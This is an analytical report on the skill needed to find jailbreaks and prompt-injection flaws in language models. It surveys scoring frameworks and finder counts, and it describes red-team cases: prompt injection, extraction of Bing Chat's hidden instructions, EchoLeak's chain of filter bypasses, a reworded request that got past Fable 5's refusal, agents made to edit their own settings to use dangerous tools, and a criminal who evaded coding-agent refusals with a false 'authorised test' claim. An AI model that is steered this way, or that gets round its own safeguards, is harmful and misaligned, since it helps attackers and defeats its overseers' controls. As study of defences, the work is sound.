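Anthropic's draft adds up scores on four axes to give a level from 0 to 4. Two of the axes, ease of weaponization and discoverability, relate to skill with language models. Discoverability mixes how hard a technique is to find with how secret it is, so it doesn't measure skill alone. A technique that takes months of specialist work scores zero, but an easy jailbreak can also score zero if the only person who has noticed it is a trusted reporter who is keeping it confidential.

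The overall level also depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, this would have been a serious jailbreak. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, and scoring would stop there. Finding the jailbreak would have taken the same skill in both cases.

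Amazon and Meta are also among the Frontier Model Forum's six members, so the companies behind its framework make many of the models it applies to. Tom's Hardware reports that the framework has four ratings, each from zero to three. Capability gain and capability scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. Severity and likelihood combine into a final rating from low to critical, with capability gain counting most.

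Ease of deployment rates only the expertise needed to repeat or exploit a jailbreak. Ease of discovery rates resources and public availability rather than expertise. According to Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak scores zero if finding it takes privileged access, specialised infrastructure or heavy spending on model usage, and three if anyone can look the technique up and use it. Kumari summarises the same factor as how easily others can find and reproduce the technique, which combines finding and reproducing in one score.

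A team might spend a month of computing to find a string of characters that bypasses a model's safeguards. While the team keeps the string secret, its ease-of-discovery score is zero or close to it. Once somebody posts the string online, the score is three. The higher score is useful to a developer deciding how urgently to respond, because more people could now carry out the attack. But it is a badly misleading measure of the original finder's expertise.

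| Score | What it rates | Rates the skill of finding? | Rates the skill of repeating or using? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS attack complexity | Defences that the attack has to get around | No | Only indirectly |
| 0DIN's framework | Severity, flexibility, real-world impact | No | No |
| Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Capability gain, its breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Partly, mixed with secrecy | Yes |
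| Frontier Model Forum, November 2026 | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery | Mostly cost, access and publicity | Yes |

The Forum's framework is also too new to have produced useful data. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises people not to rely on it before then. The framework covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking, but if developers adopt it and publish the individual ratings, researchers could at least learn what share of reported jailbreaks a novice can use.

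### Counting finders from credits

Credits offer a more direct way to count finders. Mosk's study covers flaws in ordinary software, where AI models are tools for finding them, but his method shows what counting the finders of language model flaws would involve.

He started with the 176,384 CVE numbers published between January 2024 and October 2026. The official record names a finder for fewer than half of them, so he added acknowledgements from the advisories of 17 vendors, two disclosure programmes and three databases of open-source advisories. With these, he had at least one finder for 73% of the flaws. He then split joint credits into separate names and removed employers and bounty platforms. He also merged names that shared an online handle or GitHub account, because the same person may use a real name in one place and a nickname in another.

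The resulting list of 41,299 "researchers" included 39,597 individual people, 1,649 teams or organisations, 14 AI systems and 10 automated tools.

| Who found the flaw | Share of flaws |
|---|---|
| Individual with no stated affiliation | 52.6% |
| Another organisation or project | 16.5% |
| The vendor's own team | 4.0% |
| Unknown | 27.0% |

Mosk put people in the first row if no source gave an affiliation for them. That group can include professionals who report flaws in their spare time or don't mention their employer, so the row doesn't show that amateurs found half the flaws. The vendors' share is probably too low, because he counted a flaw as found internally only when there was explicit evidence.

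Most finders were also rarely active. The 18,650 researchers credited with a flaw before April 2026 averaged 0.15 flaws a month, or roughly one every seven months, and in a typical month only about 6% received any credit. A few people reported far more than the rest. The pattern was similar in jailbreak contests and forums, where many people contributed once and a small group kept going.

If the counts of 18,650 researchers before April 2026 and 41,299 by the end of October cover the same kinds of credit, more than half of the finders received their first credit in those last seven months. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in a second paper titled *SoK*, examined a decade of public records and found that disclosures also more than doubled in 2026, as AI systems became much better at finding flaws in code. Some of the new finders may have needed less skill than earlier ones because a model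 did part of the work, but credits don't record this.

Nobody appears to have published a similar count for flaws in language models, though a partial one looks feasible. A researcher could take the advisories on LLM packages that Shifat and colleagues identified, collect the credits and merge duplicate names as Mosk did. This would count the people credited with finding application flaws in open-source LLM software. It would miss most jailbreakers, since 0DIN's public entries carry no names and many other jailbreaks never enter a database.

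### Why the people who report are not the people who find

Even a complete list of credits would include only people who chose to report a flaw and had their report accepted, so it would leave out several groups of finders.

- People whose finding falls outside the rules. Someone who jailbreaks ChatGPT has no reason to report it to a bounty that excludes jailbreaks, and may post it on Reddit or forget about it.
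- People who keep a jailbreak because they want to go on using it, like the Discord users who asked others not to share their prompts.
- Employees who find a flaw in their own company's model, which the company can then fix without telling anyone.
- Contractors and members of closed programmes, whose agreements may forbid them to publish.
- People who find a flaw second. An issuer can reject a CVE record that duplicates an earlier one.

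The last group matters a great deal for estimating how many people could find a given flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days (software flaws the vendor has no fix for yet) each year. If that is right, the first person to report such a flaw is often the only one who has found it. Rediscovery is probably far more common with simple jailbreaks. In the fake-news experiment, several novices thought of claiming that they wanted to protect someone, but a database that credited only the first of them would have recorded one finder.

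Credits also depend on where people decide to look. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large US firms, but not outside researchers, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. These firms began to find many more flaws in their own products. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had previously worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there afterwards, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. More of these researchers' credits then appeared in other companies' records, though their skills hadn't changed.

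The same could happen with jailbreaks if a developer began to pay for them. The number of credited finders would jump within months, mostly because people who already knew how to jailbreak a model would have a reason to report it. Comparing two models' report counts has the same problem, since the model with more reported flaws may just have the better bounty.

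## Named discoveries and the people behind them, 2022 to 2026

Flaw databases rarely record what a finder knew or how long the work took. For a few well-known discoveries, the finders, developers or journalists have published some of these details. In four of the seven cases below, someone other than the finder confirmed the flaw. In a fifth, the finders published their own proof, and the other two are still only claims.

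### A data scientist and a student

In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist who had spent months posting his experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3 on Twitter, asked the model to translate a text that contained an instruction. GPT-3 followed the instruction instead of translating it. He then warned the model, in the developer's part of the prompt, that the text might contain tricks, but the attack still worked. The programmer Simon Willison soon named the attack prompt injection, by analogy with SQL injection.

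Goodside needed no code, and anyone with an account could confirm the flaw by typing in his example. Within days, strangers were using the same idea on a remote-work site's Twitter bot, which ran on GPT-3. They got it to claim responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster, among other things, and the site took it offline. Goodside later became a prompt engineer at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers.

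Goodside may not have been the first to find prompt injection. Preamble, an AI security company, says its staff discovered it in May 2022 and reported it privately to OpenAI. If so, two separate parties found the flaw within about four months, when far fewer people used language models than today. It was probably not hard to find for anyone who spent a lot of time with GPT-3. Goodside's long practice with the model may have helped him more than his training in data science.

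In February 2023, a day or so after Microsoft announced Bing Chat, Stanford student Kevin Liu got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. He used a direct prompt injection, asking it in ordinary English to disregard its earlier instructions and report what they were.

At first nobody could be sure that the instructions were real, because a chatbot can invent a plausible list of rules. Marvin von Hagen, a student at the Technical University of Munich, then obtained matching text by posing as an OpenAI developer. The chatbot was unlikely to have invented the same rules in response to two different methods. Microsoft confirmed to the news site The Verge that the rules were genuine. Liu's original prompt stopped working within days, but he found another way to get the text.

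Both students found the leak quickly and without special access. But they may have known more about language models than the average Bing user, and nobody recorded how many other people tried and failed that week.

### A simple trigger and a difficult proof

Later in 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities discovered that a short, repetitive request could make ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot. After a while it produced unrelated text, some of it memorised from its training data. Anyone could have typed the request, and a curious user might well have found it by accident.

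Such a user would have had trouble proving that the text was training data, because OpenAI doesn't publish that data and a model can invent a convincing email signature or news story. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues addressed this problem in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They assembled roughly ten terabytes of text from the public internet, assuming that much of it was also in ChatGPT's training data. They indexed the text so they could search it quickly, then looked for exact matches with ChatGPT's output of at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words). A match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

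With about $200 worth of queries, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages that they could verify this way. They estimated that the trigger made ChatGPT output training data about 150 times as often as in normal use. Earlier tests had suggested that ChatGPT had memorised very little, apparently because its training as a chatbot hid what it had memorised.

The team discovered the attack in July, told OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later. ChatGPT later began to block such requests with a warning that they might break OpenAI's rules. The researchers pointed out that blocking one trigger doesn't remove the memorised text from the model, so another trigger might bring it out again.

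Finding the trigger took far less skill than proving the flaw. An amateur could have found the trigger and posted a strange screenshot, but most readers would reasonably have dismissed it as something the model had made up. Specialists needed programming, statistics and a great deal of storage to confirm the flaw.

### EchoLeak and the defences around Copilot

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, took specialist skill at nearly every stage. Copilot is an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents to answer an employee's questions. Researchers at Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI systems, reported in early 2025 that an outsider could steal internal data from Copilot by sending one email. The victim didn't have to click on anything or even open the email.

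The attack had to get past several defences in a row:

- Microsoft ran a filter that looked for injected instructions. The researchers wrote the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient, and the filter let it through.
- Copilot reads an email only if it seems relevant to the employee's question. The researchers made the email touch on many subjects, so that it would match many questions.
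- Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, because an attacker can hide stolen data in a web address. The researchers found a way of formatting links that the removal step missed.
- The user's browser would load images only from approved sites. The researchers sent the data through a Microsoft service that was on the approved list.

Only the first two steps depend much on language. The last two exploit application flaws. To find them, the researchers needed to know how web pages load images and which addresses Microsoft's software trusted. They must have tested each defence separately, which probably took weeks at least. A talented writer without this knowledge might have got an email past the filter but could not have got the data out.

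Microsoft confirmed the flaw, rated it critical and fixed it on its own servers before Aim Security published the details in June 2025. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

Aim Security had a commercial reason to publicise the discovery, but Microsoft confirmed it and the vulnerability has a CVE number, so nobody has to rely on Aim Security's word.

Some professionals find such flaws in one product after another. In August 2025 Johann Rehberger, an experienced red-teamer, published a long series of prompt injection flaws, many in agents that write and run code. In some of his attacks, planted text made an agent edit its own settings so that it could later use dangerous tools without asking the user. Rehberger reported the flaws to the vendors before publishing, but Willison writes in *The Summer of Johann* that an alarming number were still not fixed after 90 or 120 days.

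### The jailbreak behind the Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it on 12 June because of a jailbreak much simpler than EchoLeak. News reports quickly attributed the jailbreak to Amazon. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

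Amazon did not confirm that it had tested the model. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) quotes a spokesman who said only that governments often consult the company about security risks. Neither company's statement names the researchers or describes their training, though they were presumably security professionals.

The fullest account of the method comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and set up Microsoft's first bug bounty. Anthropic had asked her to review the researchers' paper. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5 and two other Anthropic models to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they asked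 for ordinary repair work instead, Fable 5 complied. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps.

The jailbreak therefore belongs with plain requests, the family of methods that takes the least skill. Anyone could have reworded the request, but it takes some security knowledge to see why the answer is useful to an attacker. A model has to locate a flaw to repair it, so comparing the repaired code with the original shows where the original was weak. A novice might notice only that the program had improved. Making the test scripts also took programming skill.

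It is unclear how long the work took. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday, two days after the release. The researchers may have started earlier, because Anthropic had been giving large US firms access to a related model since April. Fortune also cites an unnamed Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5, but nobody has established whether the tests were in response. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic about the jailbreak first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

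### How serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was

Anthropic accepts that the technique got past its safeguards but disputes that it was dangerous. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, the company says it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known flaws. In its later post, it adds that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

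Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models also found the flaws, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than Fable 5. The jailbreak would therefore score low for capability gain on Anthropic's draft severity scale, but Anthropic wrote that scale after the dispute and had an obvious interest in the result.

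Luta Security goes further and says the technique was not a bypass, because people who defend software need a model to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair. But Moussouris also told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had been trying to get around Fable 5's guardrails. Fable 5 refused one form of the request but answered another that yielded similar information, so it seems fair to call this a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic describes it as a borderline case. The company had set its filters to block many probably harmless requests so that dangerous ones would be less likely to get through, and it says the jailbreak unlocked only requests within this safety margin.

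Both accounts favour Anthropic, which also chose Moussouris as the reviewer. She thought she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so hardly anyone else could check her description. The two accounts do establish that the jailbreak existed and used simple wording. It is less certain how much the jailbreak would have helped a real attacker.

### What the US government ordered

The order was formally a licensing requirement, though many people described it as a shutdown. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which required the company to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the Fable and Mythos models to any other country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere.

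That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned off Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the security concern.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials to complain on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

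The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. It also questions whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it, since the user receives answers but not the model's weights or code. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and weren't required to.

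On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later, and users got the model back on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted that trying to block the technique would make the model less useful to defenders. She was apparently right about that, but wrong if she meant that Anthropic couldn't block this technique.

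### Pliny the Liberator's withheld jailbreak

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of probably the best-known jailbreaker. He has published jailbreaks for many leading models, often within hours of their release, and collects them in a public repository. In 2024 he told the *Financial Times* that breaking a leading model usually took him about 30 minutes. His public record shows years of practice, but he doesn't use his real name, so outsiders can't check his education or work history. They therefore can't tell whether he has formal training, although people sometimes cite him as proof that jailbreaking takes none.

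In July 2026 he claimed to have a universal jailbreak that worked on all the leading models, but withheld it. His record makes the claim more believable than it would be from a stranger. At least part of the claim is also plausible because the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests on GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a security newsletter.

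The evidence on Fable 5 points the other way. At the end of June, Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it, and FAR.AI's automated search didn't find one either. But that search used mostly public techniques and could easily have missed a new idea, which Pliny would presumably have needed.

His claim also depends on what he means by "universal". A technique that gets every model to swear or write a rude poem is a much smaller achievement than one that meets FAR.AI's threshold. Withholding a dangerous technique is a reasonable precaution, but Pliny could still have the claim checked without publishing anything, for example by letting an independent tester choose the requests and watch the results. Until there is a check of that kind, the claim shouldn't count as a finding.

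### Thirty minutes with Claude Opus 4.6

AIM Intelligence, a company in Seoul (not the Aim Security behind EchoLeak), announced in February 2026 that its red team had bypassed Claude Opus 4.6. The company's press release, *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026), says the model gave detailed instructions for making sarin gas and smallpox virus.

In the headline, the 30 minutes seems to be how long the attack took, while in the text it is how long after the model's release the team succeeded. Neither includes the team's preparation time. AIM Intelligence sells automated red teaming and says its researchers have published nine peer-reviewed papers, so the team must have had plenty of techniques ready. If the claim is true, it shows how fast practised specialists can work, but it doesn't show that a jailbreak takes little skill.

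AIM Intelligence links the jailbreak to a change in how Opus 4.6 treats questions about AI safety research. It cites Anthropic's documentation as showing that the model refused about 14% of such questions, down from about 60%. The release describes this as a "near-universal jailbreak vector", so the team presumably presented its requests as safety research. But a model that refuses fewer legitimate questions about safety isn't necessarily more willing to explain how to make nerve gas. The release gives no figures for how many requests the team tried or how often they worked, and no results without the pretext.

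It also doesn't name a chemist or biologist who checked the answers. The company may well have got Opus 4.6 to discuss subjects it should have refused. A qualified reviewer from outside the company would need to check the stronger claim that the instructions were usable.

AIM Intelligence also says that it broke Google's Gemini 3 Pro in under five minutes and had the model write a satirical presentation about its own failure. The presentation does not prove the jailbreak, because a model can write that kind of satire without being jailbroken.

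### Skill and consequence

The table compares what each discovery took with what came of it.

| Discovery | Finder | Skill needed to find it | Confirmed by | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, 2022 | Data scientist; possibly a security company first | Familiarity with GPT-3; no code | Anyone who repeated it | A new class of attack that still has no complete fix |
| Bing Chat's instructions, 2023 | Student | Plain English and some ingenuity | A second student, then Microsoft | Embarrassment; Microsoft blocked the first prompt |
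| ChatGPT's training data, 2023 | Academic and industry researchers | Little for the trigger; advanced for the proof | The researchers' own matching against public text, which others could check | OpenAI restricted the trigger |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Security company | Web security and close knowledge of the product | Microsoft | A critical rating and a fix; no known victims |
| Fable 5 jailbreak, 2026 | Amazon researchers | Little for the wording; security knowledge to use the answer | Anthropic and an outside reviewer | Export controls; the model was unavailable for almost three weeks |
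| Pliny's universal jailbreak, 2026 | Pseudonymous jailbreaker | Unknown | Nobody | None recorded |
| Claude Opus 4.6 bypass, 2026 | Security company | Unknown | Nobody | Publicity |

Among the confirmed cases, the discoveries that took more skill didn't have larger consequences. EchoLeak was probably the hardest to find, and Microsoft fixed it before the public heard about it. The Fable 5 jailbreak depended on a change of wording, yet it led to every customer losing access to the model. That happened much more because of who telephoned the White House than because of the jailbreak itself. If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers little that they couldn't get from other models.

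The finders' methods also fit their training fairly well. The student used conversation, the academics used a large database, and the security company looked for weaknesses in web software. People with different backgrounds may therefore find different flaws. But seven famous cases can't establish this, because they are famous partly for being unusual.

### Which discoveries become public

The news is more likely to cover a student who outwits Microsoft than a professional who finds another flaw in a coding tool. Rehberger's series described many flaws, some of them probably more dangerous than Liu's single leak, but Liu is the one named in general histories of chatbots. Anyone who learned about the subject from the news would therefore overestimate how many finders are amateurs.

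Companies that sell security add a different bias, because they have good reason to announce that they broke a famous model in 30 minutes but none to announce that they spent three weeks on another and failed. Failures tend to come out when a developer wants to show that its safeguards are strong. For example, while defending Fable 5 against the government's order, Anthropic said that government, outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak.

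Some people who find jailbreaks don't report them because doing so may get them into trouble. An article in AI Frontiers argues that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to report flaws to developers. One of its two authors runs FAR.AI, which regularly finds such flaws, so he has experience of the problem and a stake in solving it.

Criminals have even better reasons to keep quiet, and the public usually learns about their methods through their mistakes. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes an attacker with almost no hacking ability who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. He met ten objections from the tools in more than 1,000 sessions and got around them by claiming to be running an authorised security test. He kept his files on a server he had broken into, which belonged to an acquaintance of the research group OALABS.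 The owner noticed and gave the group everything, including the attacker's CV. A more careful attacker using the same pretext would probably have left no such record, so the criminals we can study are likely to be less skilled than the rest.

It may be unclear who found a jailbreak even after a server is captured. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* reports on a separate campaign, which a malware researcher discovered during a routine check of a threat database. The operator, an unknown Chinese speaker, used a DeepSeek model with a 78,000-character jailbreak prompt. The model refused nothing in more than 70 sessions. The operator may have spent months writing the prompt or may have copied it from someone else.

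Individual cases are good evidence of what is possible, but not of how many people could do it. Liu's leak proves that a student could get past Microsoft's instructions within about a day. The news coverage would have been much the same whether one Bing user in ten could have done it or one in a hundred thousand.

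## Timed attacks by hired experts on well-defended models

Few famous vulnerabilities have a reliable record of how long they took to find. Government and company testers have begun to keep such records by having skilled attackers work on a model with its safeguards in place and counting the hours until someone finds a universal jailbreak.

The time an expert needs to break a model is better evidence of the skill required than the share of harmful prompts that succeed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reports in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model refused 66% of the high-risk biology prompts, while the best models on this test refuse over 90%. Such figures are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how hard an attacker would have to work. For example, two models might each answer one dangerous prompt in ten. If the first does so unpredictably, but a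 well-known trick gets the second to answer the other nine as well, an expert might break the second in ten minutes and still be working on the first a week later.

Testers time the search for a universal jailbreak because a serious attacker needs many answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), useful help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If an attacker needed a new jailbreak for each exchange, the effort required would grow rapidly and the model would do the work less well.

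Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called hours a "pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). The hours an attack takes depend on who is attacking, and they don't include the time the attacker spent learning before the test. OpenAI says that many of its outside testers build up knowledge over successive model launches.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

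AISI is a government body that has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute says it found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. These jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Some of the jailbreaks took much more work than others. AISI compares its attacks on two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The attacks used requests that could help someone misuse biology.

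| | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Attack | Publicly known | New and complex |
| Jailbreak success rate | 98% | 89% |

This is the 40-fold increase that people often quote, but the two times are for different tasks. On the earlier system, the expert found a published attack and applied it, while on the later one, the expert had to invent an attack. The ten minutes don't include the time spent devising the published attack, which may have been days. The comparison measures how much more work an attacker had to do given what was already public, so it doesn't show that inventing an attack became 40 times harder.

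AISI doesn't name the systems or their developers, so the two may come from different companies. In another comparison, AISI found a tenfold gap between two recent models from different providers. Part of the 40-fold increase could therefore reflect differences between companies rather than six months of progress.

The institute's chapter on safeguards doesn't state how many testers took part either. If one person attacked each system, another expert might have needed two hours or twenty for the later one. A 40-fold gap is probably too large to be luck, but the exact multiple is unreliable with only one recorded time per system.

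AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. This is a plausible judgement rather than a test result. But a novice who knew where to look might have copied the ten-minute attack almost as quickly. AISI also warns that a model can comply with a harmful request but give an answer that is wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

AISI compared models' resistance to attacks from Gray Swan's 2025 contest with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies recalls that people once thought models might become hard to jailbreak simply by getting smarter, but attributes the improvement in resistance mostly to companies' investment in separate filters and in extra training against attacks. The skill an attacker needs therefore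 depends a good deal on what the developer spends on defence, and can differ widely between two equally capable models.

### The access that testers get

AISI's testers have more access than ordinary users, and sometimes get a model before its release or with different safeguards from the public version. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, models with certain guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse to test its biosecurity safeguards. They could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could attack one part of the system at a time.

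The AISI team for these tests had expertise in both red teaming and biosecurity. An hour of "expert time" may therefore draw on two kinds of knowledge that few individual attackers have.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT to give hacking tips. The article also describes an attack on an unnamed system that had refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture. The testers used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. Part of these experts' skill is evidently programming, which can let them make more attempts in an hour than a person could type in days.

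People can become expert at jailbreaking without a long career. Davies was 25 when the article appeared, and in late 2025 he said his team had been doing this work for two years.

AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response to each round's findings. In every round up to the system card's publication in July 2026, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests, often within hours. Some of them worked throughout long tasks in which the model searched for software flaws or developed ways to exploit them. A jailbreak is much less useful to an attacker if it weakens the model, but these didn't seem to lower the model's scores on public tests of hacking ability.

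OpenAI replies that AISI's testers had information that real attackers lack. They could read the exact wording of its policies and the monitoring model's reasoning, and they saw at once how the filters had classified each message. When a message was blocked, they could look up which part caused the problem and change it, while an ordinary user would have to guess.

This is a fair objection, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much time the extra access saved. Finding out would require timing equally good testers who have ordinary accounts. Those testers would also have to avoid being suspended, which could slow them down considerably.

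FAR.AI's automated search, which used mostly public techniques, found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's quick success suggests that new ideas, inside information or both can work where many familiar attacks fail. The defences may have differed between the two tests, though. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

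OpenAI published these results itself, which makes them more believable here because a company has little reason to exaggerate how quickly outsiders broke its product. It gives less information about the four private red-teaming organisations that tested the safeguards for more than a month with similar privileged access. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch, but it doesn't say how many universal jailbreaks they found or how many hours each one took.

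OpenAI says the next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That percentage can't be converted into the time an expert would need to jailbreak Astra. Experts might now need days instead of hours, or they might get through almost as fast as before with a method that isn't in OpenAI's test set.

### How Anthropic's filters work

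Anthropic has tested its defences on much larger groups of attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that the company built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The researchers began with a "constitution", a list in plain English of the kinds of content to allow and to block. It allowed explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without the usual training to refuse then wrote questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers had these examples translated, reworded and disguised with known jailbreak techniques, and trained the filters on the results.

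The input filter checks what the user sends, and the output filter checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the output filter estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate passes a set threshold.

The output filter works against many attacks that succeed on the model itself. A role play or a string from white-box optimisation may get the model to comply, but the answer still contains dangerous information in readable form. An attacker could ask for an encoded answer, so the researchers trained the input filter to block attempts to set up a code. To succeed, the attacker has to get a request past the input filter, make the model answer it, and get the answer past the output filter with enough detail to be useful.

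### Thousands of hours and no universal jailbreak

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version through a bug bounty on HackerOne. It offered up to $15,000, depending on how many of ten forbidden questions they got answers to.

The group included experienced red-teamers, but that doesn't show how much the others knew. Anthropic counted only 183 active participants, so many of those invited did little or nothing. The number of people invited is therefore a poor measure of the expertise used against the filters.

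The researchers estimated the total time from usage logs, calibrated with participants' own reports. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's summary uses the low end of this range and reports over 3,000 hours. By the central estimate, active participants averaged about 26 hours each, far longer than AISI needed for either of its two timed biology attacks.

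No participant got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unrestricted model's answers, the best participant had answers to six. The filters let some harmful information through, but no single method worked on every question.

One report seemed to succeed completely, but only because the software went on sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the output filter had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues reasonably didn't count this application flaw against the filter, although it would still have helped an attacker who wanted the information.

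Thousands of hours split among many people also differ from the same hours spent by one expert. Most participants presumably began with the same popular tricks and so spent much of their time repeating one another's failures. One person working those 4,720 hours full time would have had more than two years to build on partial successes.

The prize may also have limited how much effort professionals made, because they could spend weeks on the filters and earn nothing. Someone who badly wanted a weapon might carry on for months without pay.

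Anthropic designed the filters, chose the ten questions and decided what counted as success, so it had an interest in the outcome. The paper does report the partial successes and the software fault, however. It also discloses that the early version refused far more requests than later ones did, which matters because a filter is easier to make secure if it can block a lot of harmless questions.

The researchers then built a more practical version for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It increased refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points, but increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with it, compared with 14% without it. These rates come from a set of prepared attacks, so they don't show how long a determined person would need to jailbreak the model.

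### The public demo and later versions

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude protected by these filters for a week. Participants had to get Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

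That works out at about 925 hours of collective effort for each success, and 3,700 for the one universal jailbreak. People who failed spent most of that time, so the winner needed far less than 3,700 hours. The average participant spent about 11 hours.

The methods that worked in the demo included encodings, role play, harmless words in place of dangerous terms, and prompt injection. None of these requires access to a model's internals or the ability to train one. The winners probably needed a good sense of what each filter could recognise, which they could have gained by experimenting. Anthropic didn't describe the winners' training when it announced the results, so we can't tell whether they were professionals.

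The demo also shows that one test in which nobody finds a universal jailbreak proves little. The earlier group had found none in a comparable number of hours, but a different group found one in a week. Although the two groups faced different questions and perhaps different versions of the filters, either result alone could easily have been misleading.

Anthropic described a redesigned version in January 2026. A check that takes little compute screens every conversation by looking at the model's internal activity, and passes suspicious ones to a stronger filter that reads the question and answer together. Reading them together makes it harder to hide a request by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces or asking the model to disguise its answer. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, human testers found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak.

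The next month, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Human testers can therefore search for hundreds of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, even if one exists, because they haven't thought of the right method.

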